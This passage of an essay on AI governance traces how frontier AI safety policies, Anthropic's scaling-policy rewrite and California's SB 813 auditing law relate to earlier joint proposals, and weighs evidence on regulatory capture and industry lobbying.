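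Other parts of the rewrite moved closer to the 2023 proposals. Anthropic promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. These reports include models that only its own staff use if those models add significant risk, an issue Shevlane and colleagues had raised. A report needs independent review only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version, so outside scrutiny is still weak.

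California's SB 53 was already in place when Anthropic announced its risk reports, so the law and company policy may have been influencing each other by then. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's reports contain much the same information as the quarterly reports California requires and the safety reports in the EU code. Some of what looks like voluntary progress could be companies preparing for legal duties.

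Holden Karnofsky's role makes it hard to describe the rewrite as a company discarding an outside idea. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop responsible scaling policies and pitch them to companies. He later joined Anthropic, where he led the work on version 3.0 and decided that an important part of the idea had been a mistake. People who trust him will see this as learning from experience, while sceptics will note that he changed his mind after joining the company and that his wife is its president. The published record can't rule out either reading.

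It isn't yet clear whether other companies will follow. In December 2025, METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, which leaves seven if no other company has changed its policy. Williams and Freund worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They were less troubled by the change at Anthropic itself, partly because they had never expected it to pause. METR lists four further versions of Anthropic's policy since the rewrite, up to 3.4.

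### Why the papers and the policies match

The company policies resemble the 2023 papers so closely that coincidence is unlikely. Outsiders may have persuaded the companies, the companies may have written down what they already planned to do, or everyone may have been drawing on the same discussions.

**Persuasion** has the best direct evidence in Anthropic's case. The company named the people who suggested the policy and advised on it, and Karnofsky and METR had set out to promote the idea. Some evidence also suggests that the policy changed what Anthropic did. Amodei said in 2023 that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. Anthropic later said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are the company's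 claims about its own good behaviour, so they deserve some scepticism. But hiring and building classifiers cost money, and a company that was only describing its existing plans wouldn't have needed to do more than before.

No similar evidence is available for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Employees of both signed the May and July papers, and Google DeepMind's staff led the May one. Those employees may have argued for a policy to their own managers, in which case it would be misleading to say that outsiders persuaded the company.

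**Existing intentions** explain the easier parts of Anthropic's policy quite well. The company said that it had already committed to many of the level 2 measures, which applied to its current models, and that they overlapped substantially with its July promises to the White House. The rewrite also fits this explanation, because Anthropic kept the protections it had already put in place and gave up the pause commitment when keeping it looked too burdensome. But existing intentions can't easily explain why Anthropic made that commitment in the first place. A company that only wanted to record its plans could have left it out, as Amazon and xAI did in policies that set no conditions for stopping development.

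A shared discussion best explains the timing. Christiano and Anthropic's Jack Clark both signed the May paper, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, commented on it. When METR published its description of responsible scaling in September, it could already cite a California state senator and a British cabinet minister who had talked about the idea. They must have heard about it from another source, and private conversations are the obvious possibility.

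These explanations are probably all partly true for Anthropic. Christiano and ARC Evals seem to have supplied the basic design during a discussion that already included Anthropic. Amodei and his co-founder then turned that design into a policy and filled in the lower levels with things the company was already doing.

Comparing companies is one way to test whether taking part in the papers affected their policies. Five of the 12 companies with policies had an employee who signed at least one of the 2023 papers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and, if its research arm counts, Cohere. In METR's comparison, four of those five had conditions for halting development, compared with four of the other seven. Four of the five set capability thresholds, compared with five of the other seven. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if taking part had an influence, but they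 are far too small to mean much with 12 companies. By late 2025 a company could copy a competitor's policy, follow official guidance or ask METR for help, so having an author on staff may no longer have mattered.

Private documents from 2023 would be much better evidence. The persuasion explanation would look much weaker if Anthropic had a plan from early that year with thresholds and a promise to pause, and much stronger if its plans had no such promise until ARC Evals sent a draft. The useful documents are Amodei's early drafts, ARC Evals' comments on them, and any notes from the February 2023 workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even a short public account of who first proposed their frameworks, and when, would add more than another comparison of the published texts.

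## One idea traced from a joint paper to a California law

In September 2026, California decided to start approving some of the private organisations that inspect AI developers, though it doesn't license the developers themselves. The law, SB 813, resembles a proposal called regulatory markets, in which governments set safety goals and license competing private bodies to check that companies meet them. Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed this for AI almost seven years earlier, when both had ties to OpenAI. There is less evidence that the law came from their paper than the resemblance suggests.

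### How a regulatory market works

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued that governments lacked the money, speed and technical staff to write good rules for AI, and that letting the industry write its own rules would leave it unaccountable to the public. They proposed that governments decide what regulation had to achieve, and that private firms and nonprofits compete to find the best way of achieving it.

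Their main example was commercial drones. A tiny, deliberate change to a picture of a panda can make an AI system almost certain that it shows a gibbon, and an attacker could use a similar trick on a drone. A regulatory market would deal with the problem in five steps:

1. A government agency sets a target, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on drones in use.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can meet the target.
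3. The government requires every drone company to hire a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and pays its fees.
4. The regulator tests the company's models, perhaps with attacks the company has never seen, and sets further requirements. If the government authorises it, the regulator can also impose fines.
5. The agency audits the regulator's results and can suspend or revoke its licence if they fall short.

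A company that dislikes its regulator can switch to another, but it can't go without one. The regulators therefore compete on price and efficiency. For example, one might win customers by finding a cheaper way to make models resist attacks. They aren't supposed to compete on how safe the drones are, because they all have to meet the government's target.

Clark and Hadfield hoped the fees would attract investors and engineers to regulation. They suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become a start-up that sold regulatory services to AI companies. A regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so that a company selling worldwide might need only one regulator.

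### What happens if the regulators are lenient

A regulator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. Clark and Hadfield relied on licensing to prevent this, since a regulator that missed the government's target because it was lenient to win customers would lose its licence. But the threat works only if the government notices, and they described two cases in which private checking had failed because the government did too little.

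The first was credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead. By then, US financial rules relied on ratings, so many borrowers needed a good one to sell their debt. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that turned out to be junk in 2008. The government had barely supervised the agencies and had shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. Clark and Hadfield also cite Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker, who found that Standard & Poor's recovered from a blow to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

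The other case was Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the company select and manage the staff who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf, and did little to check their work. Government investigators found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 such staff in manufacturing and had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield thought an independent regulator would have been better than Boeing's own employees, but accepted that it too would need a government willing to pay for oversight.

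A government could catch a lenient regulator by counting car accidents and comparing one regulator's customers with another's. But there may be no biological attacks that use AI for years, and a record of zero attacks could mean that the regulator is excellent or that nobody has tried. A strict regulator and a lenient one could therefore look identical until a disaster, which makes the scheme weakest against the catastrophic risks that Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to prevent.

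In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), a journal article that grew out of a 2023 paper, Hadfield and Clark tried to apply the scheme to one of those risks. The government would license red-teaming firms to check whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon. A firm's tests would have to give "high confidence" that a model was safe from the best available attacks, and a group of government-appointed experts would decide what that standard meant. This is sensible, but it leaves the government with much of the technical judgement that the scheme was meant to get from the market. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would still need to hire more experts.

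They also warn that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI may be close to that point, since few companies can train the most capable models.

### Where Hadfield and Clark got the idea

In 2020, Clark and Hadfield called regulatory markets "a new model for regulation". In the later article, they said they were building on a model from Hadfield's 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, which was about reinventing law for the global economy. So the idea began as a general proposal about regulation, which they later applied to AI.

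In 2020, Hadfield listed affiliations with the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, a research centre at Berkeley and OpenAI. Her book came out about two years before the paper, and nothing about its subject suggests that OpenAI had a part in it. By 2026 she listed only Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute.

Clark and Hadfield also found working precedents. A 2007 British law created a board that approves the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. They said this arrangement "tracks all of the features" of their proposal. The arrangement had produced little competition, partly because lawyers who wanted a different regulator usually had to qualify for a different professional title.

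Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about medical devices. Five countries had agreed to accept a single safety audit from approved private auditors, whom the manufacturers paid. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, though they thought it too early to say how well the programme worked.

### The voluntary version

Others began to promote similar ideas. Hadfield and Clark cite a January 2024 Wall Street Journal essay in which the Anthropic investor Eric Schmidt called for a market in AI testing companies. They took this as a sign that industry was ready.

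*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) kept the competing private bodies and government supervision but made the scheme voluntary. A developer could choose to have a private body confirm it met a "heightened standard of care". In return, the law would protect it from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Clark and Hadfield had said companies should not have the option of remaining unregulated. Ball's proposal is closer to Scherer's 2016 proposal, in which certification was also voluntary and reduced a company's legal liability.

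Ball was a fellow at two think tanks and at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that promotes it, while its author is the legislator who introduces it, in this case Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom hoped to become one of the bill's private certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

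The bill's March 2025 version would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have protected developers and users from nearly all claims for injury or property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally. This was much broader than the protection Ball proposed.

In a scathing analysis, the committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lowered their standards to attract clients. Clark and Hadfield had identified the same danger, but the bill had weaker defences against it than their paper proposed. The attorney general couldn't change a certifier's plan, for example, and each certifier would audit its own independence. The committee also described a hypothetical company that noticed serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but used them anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian,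 the family would be unable to sue.

The bill changed a great deal over the next 17 months. By May 2025, certification gave a developer only a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could challenge with evidence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version would have created a state commission to approve "independent verification organizations", according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Legislature passed the final bill, still sponsored by Fathom, on 30 August 2026, as reported in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it ten days later.

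### What the law kept

The law gives an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, until January 2028 to publish criteria for approving verification organisations. It doesn't create a commission, although Gizmodo reported that it did. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs from the 2020 proposal in several important ways:

| Feature | Clark and Hadfield, 2020 | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
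|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | A government agency | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who sets the safety goals | The government | Mostly the private bodies, in plans the attorney general reviews | Existing state law, with new criteria for the bodies' work |
| Whether companies must take part | Yes | No | No |
| What companies gain | Permission to operate | Near-total protection from injury and property claims | An audit that courts can consider as evidence |
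| Who pays for the checks | The company | Presumably the company | The company may pay, but not according to the result |
| What the private body can do to a company | Impose requirements and fines | Withdraw certification | Report what it finds |
| How the government can punish a lenient body | Suspend or revoke its licence | Revoke its approval | Suspend or end its approval |

The law kept the basic idea of private inspectors approved by the government. It dropped the requirement that companies hire one, which may have been the most important part. If every company has to hire a regulator and the government holds all regulators to the same target, a strict regulator can keep its customers because they have no more lenient one to switch to. Under SB 813, a company that expects a bad report can decline to be audited, so verification organisations may be under more pressure to please companies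 than Clark and Hadfield's regulators would have been.

Government goals also became less important. Under the law, auditors check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, this includes SB 53, so an auditor could approve a company for meeting thresholds the company itself set.

A companion law, AB 1405, has stricter rules on independence. From 2029 it bans unregistered auditors from doing this work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the matter under review. If OpenAI's safety team became an auditing start-up, as Clark and Hadfield imagined, its members would have to wait a year before auditing work they had been responsible for at OpenAI.

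### Descent or resemblance

Two parts of this history are well documented. Hadfield wrote or co-wrote the book, the 2020 paper and the later article, which cites the other two. Ball's framework is linked to SB 813 through Fathom, because Ball was a fellow there, thanked three of its staff and published a similar proposal in the year the bill took shape.

The wording also overlaps. Ball wrote of a "heightened standard of care", and the March 2025 bill required private bodies to certify that developers had exercised "heightened care". This doesn't show who influenced whom, because Ball cites remarks from March 2025 and the bill's text is dated March 26. Either could have drawn on the other, or both on discussions at Fathom. Ball and McNerney also disagreed about what to regulate. Ball wanted to oversee whole companies, while McNerney agreed to amend the bill to certify only models and applications.

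The connection between Clark and Hadfield's work and Fathom's is much weaker. Ball thanks Clark among 38 people who had helped with his ideas, audience or opportunities, but doesn't say what Clark contributed. In 2025, Sen. McNerney's office said that "tried-and-true public-private governance models" had inspired the bill. It also pointed to a report the governor's working group had released the week before, which called for outside assessments of AI. The Judiciary Committee counted 21 individual supporters but didn't name them. If Hadfield was one of them, a connection would be more likely, though she could have supported the bill without influencing its text.

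SB 813 resembles the 2020 paper, and Fathom could plausibly have carried the idea from the paper to the bill, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that the idea came from the paper. Private inspection under public supervision is common enough that Fathom could have copied it from medicine or finance without reading Clark and Hadfield.

### Four answers about where the idea came from

The answer here depends on which of the four meanings of an origin claim is used. By **authorship**, at least half the credit for the 2020 paper goes to a company, because Clark, one of its two authors, worked at OpenAI. If Hadfield's half is divided equally among her four affiliations, OpenAI's share rises to 63%, about the same as the companies' share of the May 2023 paper. If any company affiliation counts, Clark and Hadfield were both company authors. Ball, in contrast, listed no AI company affiliation.

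Judging credit by **first appearance** favours outsiders. The book by Hadfield, a law professor, came before the paper, and Britain had approved competing regulators for lawyers a decade before that. But if the idea is a regulatory market specifically for AI, the earliest source traced here is Clark and Hadfield's paper, first released in December 2019. That narrower description places the origin with two people who had ties to OpenAI.

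Several people and groups share credit for developing the idea. Clark and Hadfield worked out how the scheme might apply to AI, Ball designed a voluntary version, and Fathom, McNerney and the legislative committees produced the version California adopted. AI companies will influence its further development, because the law requires the working groups on standards to include engineers from competing companies, along with safety experts.

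Fathom and McNerney have the best claim to credit for the law's **adoption**. OpenAI announced its support for both laws in a blog post on the day of the signing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Legislature had already passed SB 813, so the announcement can't explain the vote, though OpenAI could have lobbied for the bill privately. But the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, had objected to the 2025 version, and the Business Software Alliance opposed the final one because it feared separate rules for California.

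On 18 September, Newsom went further, ordering the state to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year and raising the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. Amodei had made his own proposal for outside evaluators six days earlier. If Newsom took the idea from him, this part of California's plan came more directly from a company than anything in SB 813 did.

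## Whether company co-authors bent the proposals towards company interests

AI companies have probably done more to weaken rules through lobbying than through the papers their employees co-wrote. The July 2023 paper recommends some measures that companies later opposed, including government enforcement before any harm occurs. Company authors may still have influenced which dangers and remedies the joint papers discussed, but this influence is harder to detect because it shows mainly in what a paper leaves out.

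### What counts as regulatory capture

People often use "regulatory capture" for any case in which a company helps to write a rule. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the stricter definition used so far, which requires both a harmful policy outcome and industry influence that caused it. Under this definition, a company that persuades a government to pass a good law has not committed regulatory capture.

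A paper can't be capture by this definition, because it isn't a policy outcome, though it can help cause one. Wei and colleagues list 15 ways companies influence policy, and two fit the joint papers best. One is agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. The other is academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers.

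Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other nonprofits. His team contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as an important form of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, academic capture in 10 and control of information in nine. Wei showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have raised some of these counts. The counts are best read as the concerns of a small group of well-placed people.

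One of the interviewees' worries was that companies in effect set the agenda for regulation when they announced their own frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Later laws in California, New York and the EU bore this out. But Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, while some experts also wanted innovation, competition or legal certainty. People could therefore see capture in the passage of a licensing law if they care most about competition, or in its defeat if they care most about safety.

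In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead searched news coverage for signs of capture. They defined 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the count is not a measure of how captured AI policy is.

The number also depends heavily on which articles they read. Of these, 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search, and the other 25 came from a collection of articles about capture that researchers had put together. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those 25 and only 3% of the Reuters stories. The coding required a lot of judgement too. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

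Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or ignoring an existing law, can happen without any change in policy. Writing a policy paper with outsiders is not on the list. The closest mechanisms are probably paying for research and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it.

The study is more useful for the arguments it records. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 arguments that people used to justify what companies wanted. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. None of the 11 was a call for stricter rules. The researchers were looking for arguments that excused capture, so they might not have recorded a company asking for a tough law. Even so, the study gives little support to the view that companies mainly want heavy regulation.

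### The charge that licences would shut out rivals and open models

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made this charge in June 2023, before the July paper came out. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared the campaign for AI safety to the one for Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban on alcohol. He argued that AI's bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

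Both men had something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away its models while rivals charged for theirs. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere for this reason. But an accuser with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and the same suspicion would apply to everything OpenAI's employees wrote.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, made a more detailed case. Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback on the July paper, and within days of its release he published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard argued that strict controls on developing models would concentrate an extremely powerful technology in a few companies and governments, and that the more powerful AI turned out to be, the more dangerous this would become. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

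The July paper gives some support to the complaint about open models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, and suggested developers might achieve this "by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". They also considered minimal rules for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power that would trigger regulation, because someone else could download such a model and train it past the threshold.

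These two rules in the proposals did suit some companies better than others. They could have caused serious problems for Meta, but would not have for a company that sold access to its models over the internet and kept the weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their best models.

Even so, people outside the companies also worried about open models. The July paper quotes Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, who told Congress that people could misuse open-sourced models and added, "I think we need to prevent that." Matheny signed neither paper. Some outsiders independently supported restricting open release, so the idea didn't have to come from company authors.

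The July authors also anticipated much of the criticism. They warned that licensing could centralise power in the companies that got licences, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators are competent. They expected rules that rely on private-sector expertise to lean towards industry. Their remedies included:

- subsidies to help smaller developers comply
- powers to stop companies abusing a dominant position
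- waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated
- detailed input from academics and civil society before anyone began to implement the proposals.

Warnings like these are easy to make, and a legislature could adopt the licences and ignore the subsidies. Anderljung and colleagues gave a better answer when they proposed that regulators might exempt every model trained with fewer than about 10^26 operations, because a start-up that couldn't afford a training run of that size wouldn't need a licence. One of Wei's interviewees similarly said that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

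The exemption might have shrunk over time. Because better algorithms get more from the same computing power, the July paper also discussed gradually lowering the threshold, which would have extended the rules to smaller developers. Howard's objection would have become stronger each time a regulator lowered it.

Only three of Wei's interviewees talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. Most feared that companies would get weak rules, or none. No legislature discussed here has adopted licences for developers, so any plan to use licensing to keep out competitors has not succeeded.

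A newer version of the charge doesn't depend on a law. In September 2026 Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the leading companies were "creating a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. This may be true, but it is a claim about marketing and is weak evidence of who influenced a policy paper three years earlier.

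### The charge that safety talk displaces rules on present harms

Other critics think talk of catastrophe protects companies from regulation they would like even less. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and corporations drove the sudden enthusiasm for AI safety in late 2023, and that this enthusiasm could give harmful systems "a veneer of safety".

Deepak P.'s main example is a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race. The software is working as its developers expected and nobody has hacked it, so the usual safety tests find nothing wrong. The applicant can't complain because she never learns why the system rejected her. Deepak P. thinks rules should force developers to reveal the system's code and data, its objectives, and the reasons for each decision. He found little interest in any of these among people debating AI safety.

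The July paper has the kind of gap he would expect. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted rules would suit such models better. A program that only sorts job applications would therefore fall outside their scheme. That is reasonable if another law covers the program, but if legislators have time for only one AI bill and base it on this scheme, job applicants would be left without that protection.

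Deepak P.'s evidence that this has already happened in Europe is weak. In the first draft of the EU AI Act, from April 2021, "safety" mostly referred to the safety of people, but in a European Parliament press release from December 2023, AI itself had to be safe. He infers that structural harms had become a lower priority. But the press release isn't the law, and the sentence he quotes also includes a promise to respect fundamental rights. The final Act still classifies AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk.

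The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a better example. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until human rights protections became optional. The parts on the most severe risks stayed mandatory. The displacement charge predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that attention to severe risks weakened the code, since companies had their own reasons to want fewer duties of any kind.

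Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. This version of the charge fits the history of frontier safety policies fairly well, since the later laws left developers to set most of the thresholds. It can be true even if everyone is sincere. For example, a researcher at a developer can build an excellent test for biological weapons, and a legislator can then conclude that the developer has the risk under control.

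The July authors replied that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems and that frontier regulation should be only one part of AI policy. Again, this was easy to say, but survey experiments provide firmer evidence. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news about AI to more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

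That result makes it harder to claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public. Legislators could still be distracted, because they have limited hearings and staff. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in September 2026 that existential risk was once again crowding out present dangers, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. She was criticizing the companies' public statements, which reach far more people than a white paper does.

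### What developers lobbied for

The charges imply different lobbying behaviour. A company that wants licences to keep out rivals should campaign for strict frontier rules, while one that talks about catastrophe to avoid regulation should praise such rules in general but resist them once they appear in a bill.

OpenAI's conduct in Europe looked more like the second. On 20 June 2023 Time reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people might put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the burden on makers of general-purpose systems. Employees of all three companies signed the July paper about two weeks after Time's article.

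The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 were dangerous enough to need licences, and GPT-3 was older and weaker. But the three companies were trying to move responsibility towards the businesses that used their models, whereas the July paper put it mainly on the developer.

Lobbying continued as the EU negotiated the final text. Wei's interviewees described industry efforts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Mistral, a French developer, lobbied for an exemption with the help of Cédric O, a former French minister who had become a co-founder. Mistral had no author on either joint paper. One interviewee said 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry.

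California's SB 1047 was a closer test of the July paper. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example. Developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

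OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to act before a catastrophe. It preferred to hold developers liable for any catastrophe they caused. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

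Government enforcement before harm occurs is central to the July paper. It proposed a supervisor that could investigate developers, publish their failures, fine them and, in serious cases, keep them out of the market. Anthropic, the large developer most favourable to SB 1047, helped to remove a weaker version of pre-harm enforcement from that bill.

The companies also split over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the New York Times. He wanted a national transparency standard first, which could then replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

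These differences make industry-wide totals hard to interpret. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That can't be quite right if the money includes Anthropic's, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

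Company interests are easier to identify in campaign spending than in co-authored papers. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies, with backing from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying that governments should regulate the most advanced models and that independent experts should test them before release. Anthropic said it had been asking for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training its most advanced models, which involved some sacrifice.

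Conrad Stosz, who previously led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noticed that neither company was asking for more oversight from that agency. Instead, they proposed to set their own terms for audits and choose the evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested both companies' systems, so he has a stake in how much independence evaluators get. He is still right that this differs from the July paper, which proposed that governments decide whether a developer was complying.

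Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper while at OpenAI, was harsher. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will", in effect accusing them of weakening the cause that the paper had supported.

### Whether opposing a co-written proposal clears a company

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence against Andreessen's theory that the company wanted frontier rules as a barrier against smaller competitors. If it had, it should have welcomed a bill that applied only to the largest training runs, or at least asked for a version with licences. A defender of the theory could say that SB 1047 created no barrier because it offered no licence. But OpenAI also fought for lighter rules in Europe, and the two campaigns together are hard to explain if it secretly wanted heavy regulation.

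OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 could still count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, which covers companies that weaken or defeat a law as well as those that use one against competitors. It would qualify if the bill was in the public interest and lobbying caused the veto, but both conditions are hard to establish. Newsom said he objected partly because the bill covered only the largest models and didn't account for how people used them. Howard had made a similar argument against the July paper.

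Another possibility is that the employees who wrote the papers never spoke for their companies. The July paper states this in its note on authorship. Policy researchers and lobbyists do different jobs and may report to different managers. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, William Saunders, publicly criticised OpenAI's position on SB 1047. The next month, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. Company staff often held views that their employers lobbied against, so treating every company author as an agent of the company would be a mistake.

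OpenAI could have benefited from this split without planning it. Its researchers' work on regulation made it look responsible, while its lobbyists resisted particular rules. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. OpenAI seems more likely to have fitted this pattern than to have schemed to win licences or simply followed its researchers' advice.

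Anthropic's record is closer to what the July paper recommended, but it is a weaker test because nobody at Anthropic signed that paper. Anthropic adopted much of the May paper's advice to developers and later asked California to rely less on enforcement. These positions are compatible, because a company can favor tests and thresholds while disliking regulators.

### Signs of company influence in the text

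The companies' lobbying shows what they wanted. Comparing the July paper with what outsiders proposed on their own helps show whether company employees wrote some of those wishes into the papers.

Scherer's 2016 proposal for an AI safety agency relied mainly on strict liability for uncertified systems. Anderljung and colleagues discuss voluntary certification, enforcement by a supervisor, and licences as ways to make developers comply. They don't list liability, and a sceptic could suspect that a company lawyer influenced the omission.

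A more ordinary explanation for why the July paper left out liability is that it proposed rules only for models that could do so much damage that remedies after the fact would be too little. Making a company pay doesn't help much after a pandemic, especially if the damages exceed what the company is worth. Leaving out liability also didn't match what Anthropic later wanted. When it lobbied on SB 1047, it asked for more reliance on liability and less on enforcement before harm occurs.

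Their plan for setting standards is more suspicious. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society, some of those practices would become standards, and the standards might eventually become law. A former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed gave a very similar warning, that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

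Still, outsiders also recommended having developers write their own commitments first. METR's 2023 description of responsible scaling policies started this way, and METR has no obvious reason to save companies money. Very few people outside the companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities in 2023, so a draft standard could hardly have come from anywhere else.

OpenAI judges a model's danger by how much it adds to what people could already do. This practice is the best candidate for a company idea that lightened the companies' burden. The idea is sensible, and outsiders could easily have reached it too, but it becomes more lenient as AI spreads. If a competitor has released a model that gives dangerous advice, the next company can say its own model adds nothing new. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular year, as OpenAI later did for itself.

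Drafts would be better evidence than any comparison of this kind. A draft showing that a company's legal department had struck out a section on liability would be direct evidence of bending, as would an email in which an outside author gave up a recommendation to keep a company colleague's name on the paper. Nobody has published either. The July paper's loose authorship rule also made such bargaining less necessary, because an author who disliked a section could sign anyway.

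### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence about what happens when companies take part in research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

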